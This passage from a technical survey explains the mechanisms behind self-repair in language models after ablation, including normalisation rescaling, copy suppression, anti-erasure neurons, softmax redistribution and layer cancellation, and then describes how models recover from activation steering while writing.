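Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head in the last layer of a model in which no later head or MLP layer can respond. Let r be the final stream and w the vector that reads off the correct token's logit, so that

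logit = (w · r) / σ

The ablation adds a vector Δh to the stream and changes σ to σ′. The new logit is therefore

new logit = (w · r) / σ′ + (w · Δh) / σ′

The direct effect, DE, uses the old divisor, so DE = (w · Δh) / σ. Rewriting both terms with the old divisor and subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × DE

Self-repair is this change minus DE, which simplifies to

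self-repair = (σ/σ′ − 1) × (logit + DE)

The second bracket is the logit that would have remained if σ had not changed.

Suppose the correct logit is 12, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02. If σ stayed the same, the logit would fall to 11.5. The smaller divisor adds 2% of 11.5, or 0.23, which restores 46% of the loss. A ratio of 1.05 would add 0.575, and the logit would end up higher than before. When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation can respond, the correct logit rose on some tokens even though the head had been raising it.

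The stream gets shorter because components that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions. If a head adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10 and both point the same way, the full stream has length 11, and removing the head gives a ratio of 1.1. If they are at right angles, the full length is √101, about 10.05, and the ratio is only 1.005. If they point in opposite directions, removing the head lengthens the stream from 9 to 10, and the other components' contributions shrink after normalisation.

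The ratio also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on every token after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation and on 90.66% after resample ablation. A replacement output from another text adds some length back, though it is unlikely to point in the same direction as the residual stream.

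Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it strengthens whatever the model still predicts without the head and cannot recover any information that the head supplied. If the correct token and a rival are 10 logits apart after the ablation, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2, whichever token is ahead.

### How much of self-repair is rescaling?

To estimate how much normalisation contributes, Rushing and Nanda took the total self-repair on each token and subtracted the changes in what later heads and MLP layers contributed. They attributed the remainder to σ. This remainder averaged about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers of several models.

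Rushing and Nanda present this figure as a rough indication, partly because they clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. If rescaling restored more than the whole loss on three tokens out of ten and nothing on the other seven, the clipped average would be 30%, the same as if it had restored 30% on every token. They acknowledge that their figure may be closer to the first case. Clipping also turns negative values into zeros, which raises the average. The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, not of self-repair. If a model restores 60% of a head's direct effect, and rescaling restores 30% of the direct effect, then rescaling supplies half of the self-repair.

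Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for the final normalisation. They asked language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons towards the values they took on a matching statement with the opposite answer, sometimes well past those values, and measured how much a later neuron's contribution to the verdict changed. For three of their models, they calculated that the final normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of that change.

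In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one later neuron normally lowered the correct verdict's margin on true statements by 2.86. Under the strongest intervention it raised the margin by 4.08, a change of 6.94. The normalisation multiplied contributions by 0.89 in that run, which by itself would have changed the neuron's contribution from −2.86 to about −2.55. That is 4.5% of the total change, the largest share among the tabulated cases. In half of those cases, the normalisation would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. Because it multiplies by a positive number, it cannot change a contribution's sign.

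The two percentages measure different effects of rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate its effect on the whole logit, and Ahmad and colleagues estimate its effect on one later component. In the example above, a ratio of 1.02 restored 0.23 because it enlarged a remaining logit of 11.5. The same ratio would raise a backup's contribution of 0.3 by only 0.006. If that backup rose to 1.7, rescaling would explain 0.4% of its rise, but it could still restore a large part of what the ablated head contributed.

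The interventions also differ. Deleting an important component tends to shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced a value with an opposing one, which was larger than the original in the strongest interventions. The stream then became longer on true statements in the Gemma and Qwen models. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's, and they still recommend controlling for σ in experiments that delete components.

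An experiment by Gong and colleagues helps to separate rescaling from the response of backup heads. They held the divisor at its original value in every normalisation step of GPT-2 small, including those inside the layers, and again ranked heads by how much more each mattered without the name movers. The probability that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 94.1% to 98.3%. It should have fallen if rescaling had created the apparent backups. Rescaling had mostly been adding to the apparent importance of unrelated heads.

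### Copy suppression

After "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. L10H7, an attention head in layer 10, responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) named this behaviour and showed that it is the head's main role.

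Part of McDougall and colleagues' evidence comes from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that L10H7 lowers most when it attends to that token. They also replaced the head with a restricted version that could do little except suppress words the model was already predicting. On ordinary web text, this version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities.

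Copy suppression produces self-repair because it depends on an earlier prediction. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" to the stream. L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer, L11H10, then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the two heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less, which offsets part of the loss.

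To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input the two heads received from the name movers with values from sentences containing unrelated names. Both heads had previously attended more to "Mary" than to "John". After the change, the difference in attention fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

They measured a component's share of self-repair by dividing the change in its contribution by the sum of the changes in all later components:

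share = (after − before) / sum of (after − before) over all later components

Suppose an ablation changes the combined contribution of the two suppression heads from −2.0 to −1.2, that of the backups from 0.5 to 1.9, and that of everything else from 1.0 to 0.8. The changes are 0.8, 1.4 and −0.2, which add up to 2.0. The suppression heads therefore account for 40% of the total, even though they still oppose the right answer after the ablation. In GPT-2 small, the two suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39%. A component whose contribution falls reduces the total, which makes the other shares larger.

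Suppression is useful in the intact model. Removing L10H7's direct contribution changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident in its predictions to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form during training to curb overconfidence, or to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, but they have not established which. In either case, self-repair would be a by-product.

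A model can also compensate for the loss of a suppression head. When L10H7 has already lowered the logit of "love", L11H10 suppresses it less. If an experimenter ablates L10H7, L11H10 suppresses it more, so the logit stays low. An ablation study could therefore underestimate the importance of components that oppose a prediction, as well as those that support it.

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia models. Gupta and colleagues measured it in Pythia-410M while removing ten name-copying heads one at a time, and by the tenth removal it had almost disappeared. The details vary even between models of the same size. In another version of GPT-2 small, trained at Stanford, one head behaved somewhat differently from L10H7. It opposed the correct name less after an ablation even though it had attended to both names equally from the start.

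### Neurons that stop erasing

MLP layers can also erase part of an earlier component's output, as in the toy equation with two solutions. When an experimenter ablates the earlier component, the erasure stops, which helps offset the loss. This is called anti-erasure, and it requires a causal link between the two components. If a third component drove both, the MLP layer would keep subtracting after the ablation, and nothing would offset the loss.

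McGrath and colleagues found anti-erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, they found the neuron whose contribution rose most. In most cases this neuron had been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole had usually been raising the correct logit, so its total alone would not have shown that any of its neurons were erasing.

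Choosing the neuron that rose most favours neurons that started low, which may explain some of these negative starting values. However, the most responsive neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M were also typically erasing. In Llama-7B, only the single most responsive neuron was erasing on average, so the others must have been repairing in some other way.

A few neurons can produce a surprising amount of self-repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40% of cases a single one restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons that repaired most varied from token to token. Rushing and Nanda listed the top ten for each token in Pythia-160M, and no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens. Different neurons probably erase different kinds of prediction, which would explain why the same ones tended to recur within a prompt but not between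 prompts.

Anti-erasure by these few neurons is only part of the layer's response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons hardly change after an ablation, while the changes in the other 40% are mostly small and largely cancel out. Suppose three neurons add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the logit, and hundreds of others together subtract 0.2. The layer's net repair is 0.4, so the three neurons' total of 0.6 is 150% of it. Such a percentage is a poor guide to how many neurons responded. In Pythia-410M, even the thousand neurons that repaired most accounted for only about half of all the change in the layer, counting both increases and decreases.

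### Softmax redistribution

An attention head gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value vector, which carries the token's information, by the token's weight and outputs the sum. Because the weights add up to 1, lowering one token's score increases the weight of every other token.

If the tokens that gain weight carry the same information, the output hardly changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In the following example, adapted slightly from the paper, tokens 1 and 2 have a value of 1 and token 3 has a value of 0.

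| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Token 1 removed, other weights held | 0 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Token 1 removed, other weights free | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Redistribution restores about 0.47 of the 0.49 that would otherwise be lost when token 1 is removed. Edin and colleagues compare the two tokens to the inputs of an OR gate. The tokens also resemble the two identical parts described earlier, in a system that divides by the number of parts still working. This is compensation as well as redundancy, because token 2's weight changes even though its value does not.

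The same arithmetic defeats a common shortcut. Ablating every component in turn is slow, so researchers often estimate importance from gradients, which give the rate at which the output responds to a very small change. One backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for all its components. Let z be the output logit, aⱼ the score of token j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the rate at which z rises with that weight. Raising aⱼ increases token j's own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and reduces the weight of each other token k at the rate sⱼsₖ. The combined effect on the logit is

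∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × sum over k ≠ j of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term in the sum compares token j with one other token. The term is zero if both contribute equally, because what one gains the other loses, and close to zero if the other token has little weight. When all the tokens with substantial weight carry similar information, no term in the sum is large.

In the example, if z is the head's output, g is 1 for the first two tokens and 0 for the third. The gradient for token 1's score is 0.49 × (0.49 × 0 + 0.02 × 1), or about 0.01. If token 2 carried irrelevant information, with g = 0, the gradient would be 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. The model gives token 1 the same weight in both cases, but the gradient makes its score look about 25 times less important when g is 1 for token 2.

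Adding the gradients for tokens 1 and 2 does not solve the problem, because their sum is about 0.02, while removing both tokens lowers the output by 0.98. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the scores, and a very small change to both scores leaves nearly all the attention where it was. Edin and colleagues therefore alter the gradient calculation itself.

They looked for attention self-repair in instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took the 1% of attention weights that mattered most to the output, kept those where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01, and counted a case if these tokens' g values were nearly equal. They found cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than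 the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

The count depends on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues chose only to get a manageable set of examples. The count also does not measure how much self-repair this mechanism explains. The cases concern individual attention scores, whereas most of the other experiments removed whole heads or layers. Redistribution matters in those experiments when the ablated component had helped a later head find a token. If the later head finds a similar token instead, the ablated component will seem unimportant.

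### Overlap and the unexplained remainder

In both copy suppression and anti-erasure, a later component stops opposing a signal that the ablation has removed. The main difference is that a suppression head finds its target by attending to an earlier word. Ahmad and colleagues describe both kinds of component, along with some of the backup heads, as counterweights.

Copy suppression also uses softmax. When a suppression head's attention moves away from "Mary", it moves to tokens with different content, which changes the head's output and so repairs the logit. In attention self-repair, by contrast, attention moves to tokens with similar content, so the output stays nearly the same.

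Backup heads are harder to explain. McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the copied name. Without that output, they attend to the name more and copy it. This effect doesn't seem to depend only on the part of the output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", because most backup heads behaved much as before when McDougall and colleagues removed that part. Something else in the output must be reducing their attention to the name, but its nature is unknown.

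Gupta and colleagues found another difference between suppression heads and backup heads in Pythia-410M by cutting only the direct connections from the copying heads to selected later heads. The suppression heads still suppressed less, as they did after a full ablation. The backup heads did not respond, or contributed slightly less, so their response to a full ablation must depend on other components in between. Suppression and backup therefore seem to be separate mechanisms in this model, even though the same ablation triggers both.

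We have no reliable figure for the share of all self-repair that remains unexplained. On the name task in GPT-2 small, copy suppression accounts for 39% of the net response and other components for the remaining 61%. Backup heads supply much of that remainder, but researchers only partly understand what triggers them. We cannot subtract Rushing and Nanda's 30% from the remainder, because it is a percentage of the direct effect and comes from different experiments, on ordinary text. They decided against giving a similar summary figure for anti-erasure neurons because small changes to the experiment could alter the result.

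A proper estimate would require blocking each mechanism separately and in combination within one set of ablations. The combinations matter because the mechanisms affect one another. For example, if a backup head adds 1.4 to a logit and σ/σ′ is 1.02, the final normalisation raises that addition to 1.428, and the extra 0.028 depends on both mechanisms.

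## Does the network respond to damage, or stop opposing a signal?

When an experimenter ablates an important component of a language model, the contributions of some later components rise. This could be recruitment, in which parts that did little in the intact model start working when others fail. It may instead be release, in which later parts oppose an upstream signal all the time and the ablation only removes that signal.

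Responding to damage and ceasing to oppose a signal can produce the same total effect. The two explanations differ over what the later parts were doing before the ablation, and often over how those parts should respond to a partial loss. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the loss reaches some threshold, whereas a component that opposes a signal should oppose it proportionally less as the signal weakens. Deleting a component shows the response to only one size of loss, so it cannot distinguish these patterns. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened a signal by degrees, and they conclude that self-repair is a release of opposition to the signal.

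### A scale for the strength of an ablation

Their true-or-false experiments used versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer that differed only in the fact it asserted. Ahmad and colleagues call the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict the core. When they set a core neuron to a value v, they express that value as a dose:

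λ = (v − m) / h

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its partner, the opposite statement, and h is half the difference between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes its information about the answer, and a dose of −1 gives it its activation on the partner.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4 and half the difference, h, is 2. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. If the activations for another pair are 5 and 4, zero ablation is a dose of −9. The average of all four activations is 4.25, so mean ablation gives the first pair a dose of about 0.1 and the second a dose of −0.5.

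The same method gives different doses to different statements. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, mean ablation sometimes produced a dose as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation had roughly even odds of leaving the core nearly unchanged or nearly reversing it, depending on whether the replacement came from a statement with the same answer or the opposite one. This variation in dose may explain some of the apparent noise in self-repair.

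### A straight-line response

To measure what a later unit contributed at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the same dose on its own scale. The fall in the correct answer's lead is the unit's contribution, E. It is positive if the unit supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. They propose that for doses between −1 and 1

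E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the answer, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and so contributes less when the signal weakens.

For the Qwen2.5-7B neuron whose contribution changed sign in the normalisation test, own is −1.78 and γ is −1.16 on true statements.

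| Dose λ | State of the core | Contribution on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −2.94 |
| 0.5 | Signal halved | −2.36 |
| 0 | No signal | −1.78 |
| −0.5 | Half reversed | −1.20 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | −0.62 |

The measured values at the two ends were −2.86 and about −0.38. An experimenter who removed the core's signal would see this neuron's contribution rise by about 1.16 and might mistake the neuron for a backup, although it still opposes the right answer. The line is inaccurate for doses that no statement produces. At a dose of −7, it predicts a contribution of 6.36, but the measured value was 4.08.

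Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, most of them single neurons and the rest mainly parts of attention heads. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A unit needed only a slope reliably different from zero to count, so the 68 may include units whose responses did not closely follow a straight line. The proportion of counterweights does not describe these models in general, because the researchers chose units whose weights raise or lower words such as "true", "false" and "lie". The proportion also varied between models, from all 18 in Llama to 11 of 19 in Mistral.

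A better test of the line is whether it predicts the contributions at new doses. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The share of variance the lines explained ranged from 65% in Mistral to 91% in Llama. Ahmad and colleagues had to give each unit one value of own for true statements and another for false ones. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average.

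The new doses lay between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might have predicted the new responses well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted them with about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, so the responses are slightly curved. The results are evidence against a sharp switch within this range, but they don't favour a straight line over other smooth curves.

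The researchers repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Five of the seven are heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backup name movers. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backups had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The tenth head, L11H10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also held L10H7 fixed, which suggests that L11H10 receives the name movers' signal largely through L10H7.

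### What a negative slope leaves open

A negative slope does not show that a unit opposed the answer in the intact model. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 when the core is intact, 1 when the core carries no signal and 2 when the signal is reversed. It is a counterweight by the definition above, but an experimenter would see a dormant part that starts to contribute when another fails. The unit follows the rule f = u − x from the earlier toy model, which responds to a loss exactly as erasure does but starts from zero.

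At least one of the 52 counterweights, a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral, looks like this. Its own is 0.095 and its γ is −0.093, so the line puts its contribution at 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues could still call this release, because the core's signal had held the neuron's contribution down. But the neuron had not been opposing the answer, and "recruitment" fits just as well. The dose experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against a switch than against recruitment that grows with the loss.

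The evidence is also limited. The work is a preprint and, apart from the ten heads in GPT-2 small, covers only one true-or-false task, measured at a single token position. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some units have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only under ablation. Their selection method could also have missed backup units whose weights have no obvious link to truth or falsity.

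### The case for recruitment

The backup name movers are the best candidates for recruitment because ablating them one at a time hardly affects the intact model. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of these ablations, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed identified the same backups well.

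Together, the backups already favoured the right name in the intact model, so they were not entirely dormant. Their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, so the group has no single threshold at which it switches on. Their joint contribution started out positive and then nearly tripled, which means the backups copied the name more than before rather than merely ceasing to oppose the right answer.

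Rushing and Nanda suggest how this could happen without any part that detects damage. Under the *iterative-inference hypothesis*, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction at every depth, and each layer reduces the remaining error. In the name task, an early component might write a signal that the sentence needs a name. The first head able to copy a name would do so and write a second signal that the job is done. If an experimenter ablated that head, the first signal would remain and the second would never appear, so a later head would copy the name.

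Rushing and Nanda looked for such a completion signal by adding heads' outputs back into the same heads' inputs. Some heads then contributed less, and their contribution fell further as more of the output was added, as we would expect if the output were a signal to stop. Other heads contributed more, and some did both on different tokens. They also gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups began to copy names, so both groups seem to respond to the same signal. A weakness of this second test is that supplying the earlier stream is equivalent to zero-ablating everything between the two groups.

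*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) supports the idea of gradual refinement in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers skipped its layers one at a time, mostly on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers wrote, but it still affected the prediction. When the researchers passed the residual stream at each depth through the unembedding, the result moved steadily towards the final prediction over the second half.

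The same experiment casts doubt on iterative inference as an explanation of self-repair. If each layer reduced whatever error remained, skipping one should change what the next ones write. However, Csordás and colleagues measured the change in a layer's whole output vector, and a small change in that vector could still change one logit a lot.

Rushing and Nanda list evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis too, including their impression that models do not repair the loss of induction heads. Some circuits also depend on a fixed order of steps. In the name task, certain heads must mark the repeated name before later heads can avoid it, so a model cannot split the work into small independent corrections across many layers. Iterative inference may apply only to simple jobs that several layers can do.

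### Layers that write against each other

If compensation happens because components stop opposing a signal, they should already oppose each other in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found such opposition between whole layers. The paper measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Across about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. When two layers add vectors of equal length with that similarity, the second removes a fifth of what the first added.

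The effect appeared in five of seven model families and was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect was absent in untrained models and emerged in OLMo 7B about a fifth of the way through training. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit. On this account, ablating a layer would leave the next with less to remove, and self-repair would be a by-product of ordinary error correction.

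In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) attribute the cancellation to a less selective mechanism. They removed the previous layer's output from the input of the next MLP layer and measured how much more that MLP then wrote in the direction of the removed output. They call this increase damping. It is anti-erasure measured along a direction in the residual stream instead of on a logit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 34% of the previous layer's output.

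The explanation lies in the gated MLPs that most recent models use. For an input z, each neuron in such an MLP adds

φ(g · z) × (u · z) × d

to the residual stream. The product u · z is the amount the neuron reads along its input direction, d is the vector it writes, and g · z is a score that controls its gate. The function φ is close to zero when the score is negative, which closes the gate. But the usual choices of φ dip slightly below zero there. One of them, SiLU, gives 1.76 for a score of 2 and −0.27 for a score of −1.

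Suppose a neuron reads 0.5 along some direction and writes along the same direction. With a gate score of 2, it adds 0.88 along that direction, and with a score of −1, it subtracts about 0.13. A single closed gate removes little, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at any token. In all ten gated models they examined, most neurons in the middle layers wrote at least partly along the direction they read. Together, these neurons shrink the average direction in the MLP's input.

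The researchers also measured the damping for the same layer's output at a different token, to test whether it is specific to what the previous layer has just written. The next MLP damped this irrelevant output slightly more. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of φ. The average similarity between adjacent layers rose from −0.18 to 0.02, but ended at −0.17 in a control that kept the negative part. This is good evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation in that model.

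The reply also explains why Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation in GPT-2. Its MLPs have no gates, but they damp earlier outputs through active neurons that write in the opposite direction to what they read. But each layer also writes so much in the same direction as the previous layer that the cosine between their outputs is positive. Removing a layer's output could therefore release damping even in a model whose adjacent layers appear to reinforce each other.

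These results support release in one respect, since the opposition exists before any ablation. They also suggest that some of the self-repair after ablating a whole layer may be a general shrinking unrelated to the layer's function. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not measure how much of a lost logit this shrinking restores.

General shrinking is a less convincing explanation for individual counterweights. The input weights of the Qwen2.5-7B neuron in the table align with the core's output 18.7 standard deviations better than those of random neurons in its layer. Across the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, better alignment went with a steeper slope but did not predict the slope's sign. But all four of their models have gated MLPs, so closed gates could still partly explain how some of these neurons oppose the core.

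### Why training would produce self-repair

Dropout is an obvious possible cause of backups, but not a necessary one, since the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still repaired itself. Patrawala and colleagues even suggest that dropout may explain why adjacent layers do *not* cancel in GPT-2 and Phi-3. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements make this unlikely. They found that GPT-2 damps earlier outputs anyway, and that Phi-3-mini's layers do cancel when the comparison excludes the part of each layer's output that all tokens share.

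Even without dropout, components may fail during training. For example, a name mover might attend to the wrong word in an unusual sentence, and a later head that copied the right name would then improve the prediction. This is plausible because later units respond to doses between −1 and 1, and the core takes values in that range on real statements. Later units probably make similar adjustments whenever a statement gives the core only a weak signal. One could test this directly by finding ordinary sentences on which the name movers contribute little and checking whether the backups contribute more.

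Calibration could produce counterweights even if no components ever fail. Suppose that two components respond to the same clue and each add 2 to a logit, although the clue justifies a total of only 3. A counterweight that subtracts a quarter of their total corrects the logit from 4 to 3. If an experimenter ablates one of the two components, the counterweight subtracts 0.5 instead of 1, and the logit falls from 3 to 1.5. The drop is 1.5 instead of 2, so the counterweight has offset a quarter of the damage, although it serves only to prevent overconfidence. The effect of L10H7 on GPT-2 small's confidence fits this account, but that effect shows what the head does in the trained model, not why training produced it.

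Self-repair may also have no function. An ablation can create combinations of activations that no text would produce, so the model was never trained to handle them. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but they became more cautious when they found that part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, which is not there to repair damage.

Closed gates may be a similar side effect. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained 51-million-parameter models from scratch without the negative part of φ, the damping was only 32% as large as with it, but the models predicted text equally well, so any benefit must have been too small for two training runs to detect. But when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further, removing the negative part raised the loss from 2.72 to 2.89, perhaps because the rest of the model had come to depend on it. The small models never developed cancellation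 between adjacent layers, so we cannot tell from them whether it is useful in larger models.

Unnatural activations are a poor explanation for the backup name movers, because these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text when no one has ablated anything.

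## Recovery from steering while a model is writing

Self-repair happens within a single pass. A model that is writing can also correct an error in later passes, because they read the words it has already written. But rereading can also make the error worse, because language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so a few sentences on the wrong topic make more of them likely.

Activation steering can show which tendency is stronger, because an experimenter can keep adding the same vector for as long as the model writes.

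### Restarts in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues put 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or organise a closet, to five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. While each model answered, they steered it towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a large set of features, many with a recognisable meaning. At every token they added the vector d for one feature to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength b:

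new stream = stream + b × d

A small b hardly changed the answers, and a large one turned them into gibberish. The researchers therefore set b separately for each feature, so that a model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with around 90 for unsteered answers. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new one wherever the text explicitly started over, for example with "wait, that's not right".

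In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. Its first attempt was about standing, sitting and lying, and scored 0. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75, though this still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of its responses. About half of these restarts improved the answer, so it recovered in 3.8% of all responses. The other four models recovered in less than 1%. Steering caused the restarts, since there were none in 7,892 unsteered trials. The restarts did not depend on sparse autoencoders either. Vectors derived from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, although in only 278 responses.

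The comparison can't show whether larger models resist steering better, because McKenzie and colleagues didn't steer all the models at the same relative depth. They steered Llama-3.3-70B, by far the largest of the five, at layer 33 of 80 because the results there were easier to interpret. They steered three of the smaller models about 60% of the way through, which left proportionally fewer layers to offset the vector. The count also leaves out any model that drifts back to the question without an explicit restart. The researchers tried to measure these recoveries with a second automatic judge, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to responses that the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery.

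Restarts are easy to encourage. When told to stop and get back on track after drifting off topic, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded, the same as without the instruction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but no higher rate of success. Restarting and staying on topic afterward therefore seem to be separate abilities.

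### Reacting to the words or to the vector

A model might start its answer over in response to the added vector itself, or only in response to the off-topic words the vector produced. To separate these two possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts succeeded. With steering on throughout, it started over in only 2% to 3% of its responses to the same questions, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

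The words alone are therefore enough to trigger a restart. Removing the vector made restarts more common, when it should have made them rarer if they depended mainly on detecting the vector. The model might still detect the vector to some extent, since steering could both provide a signal and make it harder for the model to act on that signal.

The words explain less of what happens after a restart, when the model has to stay on topic despite the continued steering. The researchers compared steered text from 447 recoveries with text the model wrote under the same steering in two other situations.

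| Text before the steered passage | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic attempt and restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, so some of the recovery comes from the model's tendency to stay on topic when the preceding text is on topic. The model's own restart raised it by about 46 points. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a correction may stabilize the model more than ordinary on-topic text does, or that the restart may activate other internal mechanisms.

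Selection could also explain part of the difference. The researchers count a restart as a recovery only if its final attempt scored better than the first, so the last row contains only successes, while the other rows include whatever the model wrote. Scoring every restart would remove this bias.

### What the restarts show about internal monitoring

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to restarts in Llama-3.3-70B. They paired the model's unsteered answers with either the question being answered or a different one, and picked 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce it.

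On 20 new questions, zeroing all 26 features lowered the restart rate from 9.6% to 5.9%. The rate of successful recovery fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a difference of only about three responses in 240, too few to confirm an effect.

Of the 26 features, eighteen were more active when the answer didn't fit the question, though some only slightly, and eight were less active. On the new questions, zeroing only those eight reduced restarts at least as much as zeroing the other eighteen. The 26 features therefore do not seem to be a simple detector of off-topic text.

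The researchers chose the features by comparing unsteered texts, so the features respond to a mismatch between question and answer. Llama-3.3-70B appears to represent that mismatch and to use it when it starts over. Even a clear signal from these features would be evidence only of this kind of monitoring, and would not show that the model can detect interference with its activations.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested models' access to their own activations more directly in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B example sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label that depended on the model's own activation along a chosen direction, and then asked it to label a new sentence. The model did best when the direction separated moral from immoral behaviour, and worse on directions that accounted for little of the variation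 in its activations. The researchers conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

Their result may overstate even that ability, because a sentence's meaning helps to predict its label. The model could have learned what the labelled sentences had in common without access to its activations. Steering would be a stricter test, because adding a vector changes the activations but not the sentence.

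### Recovery from corrupted inputs

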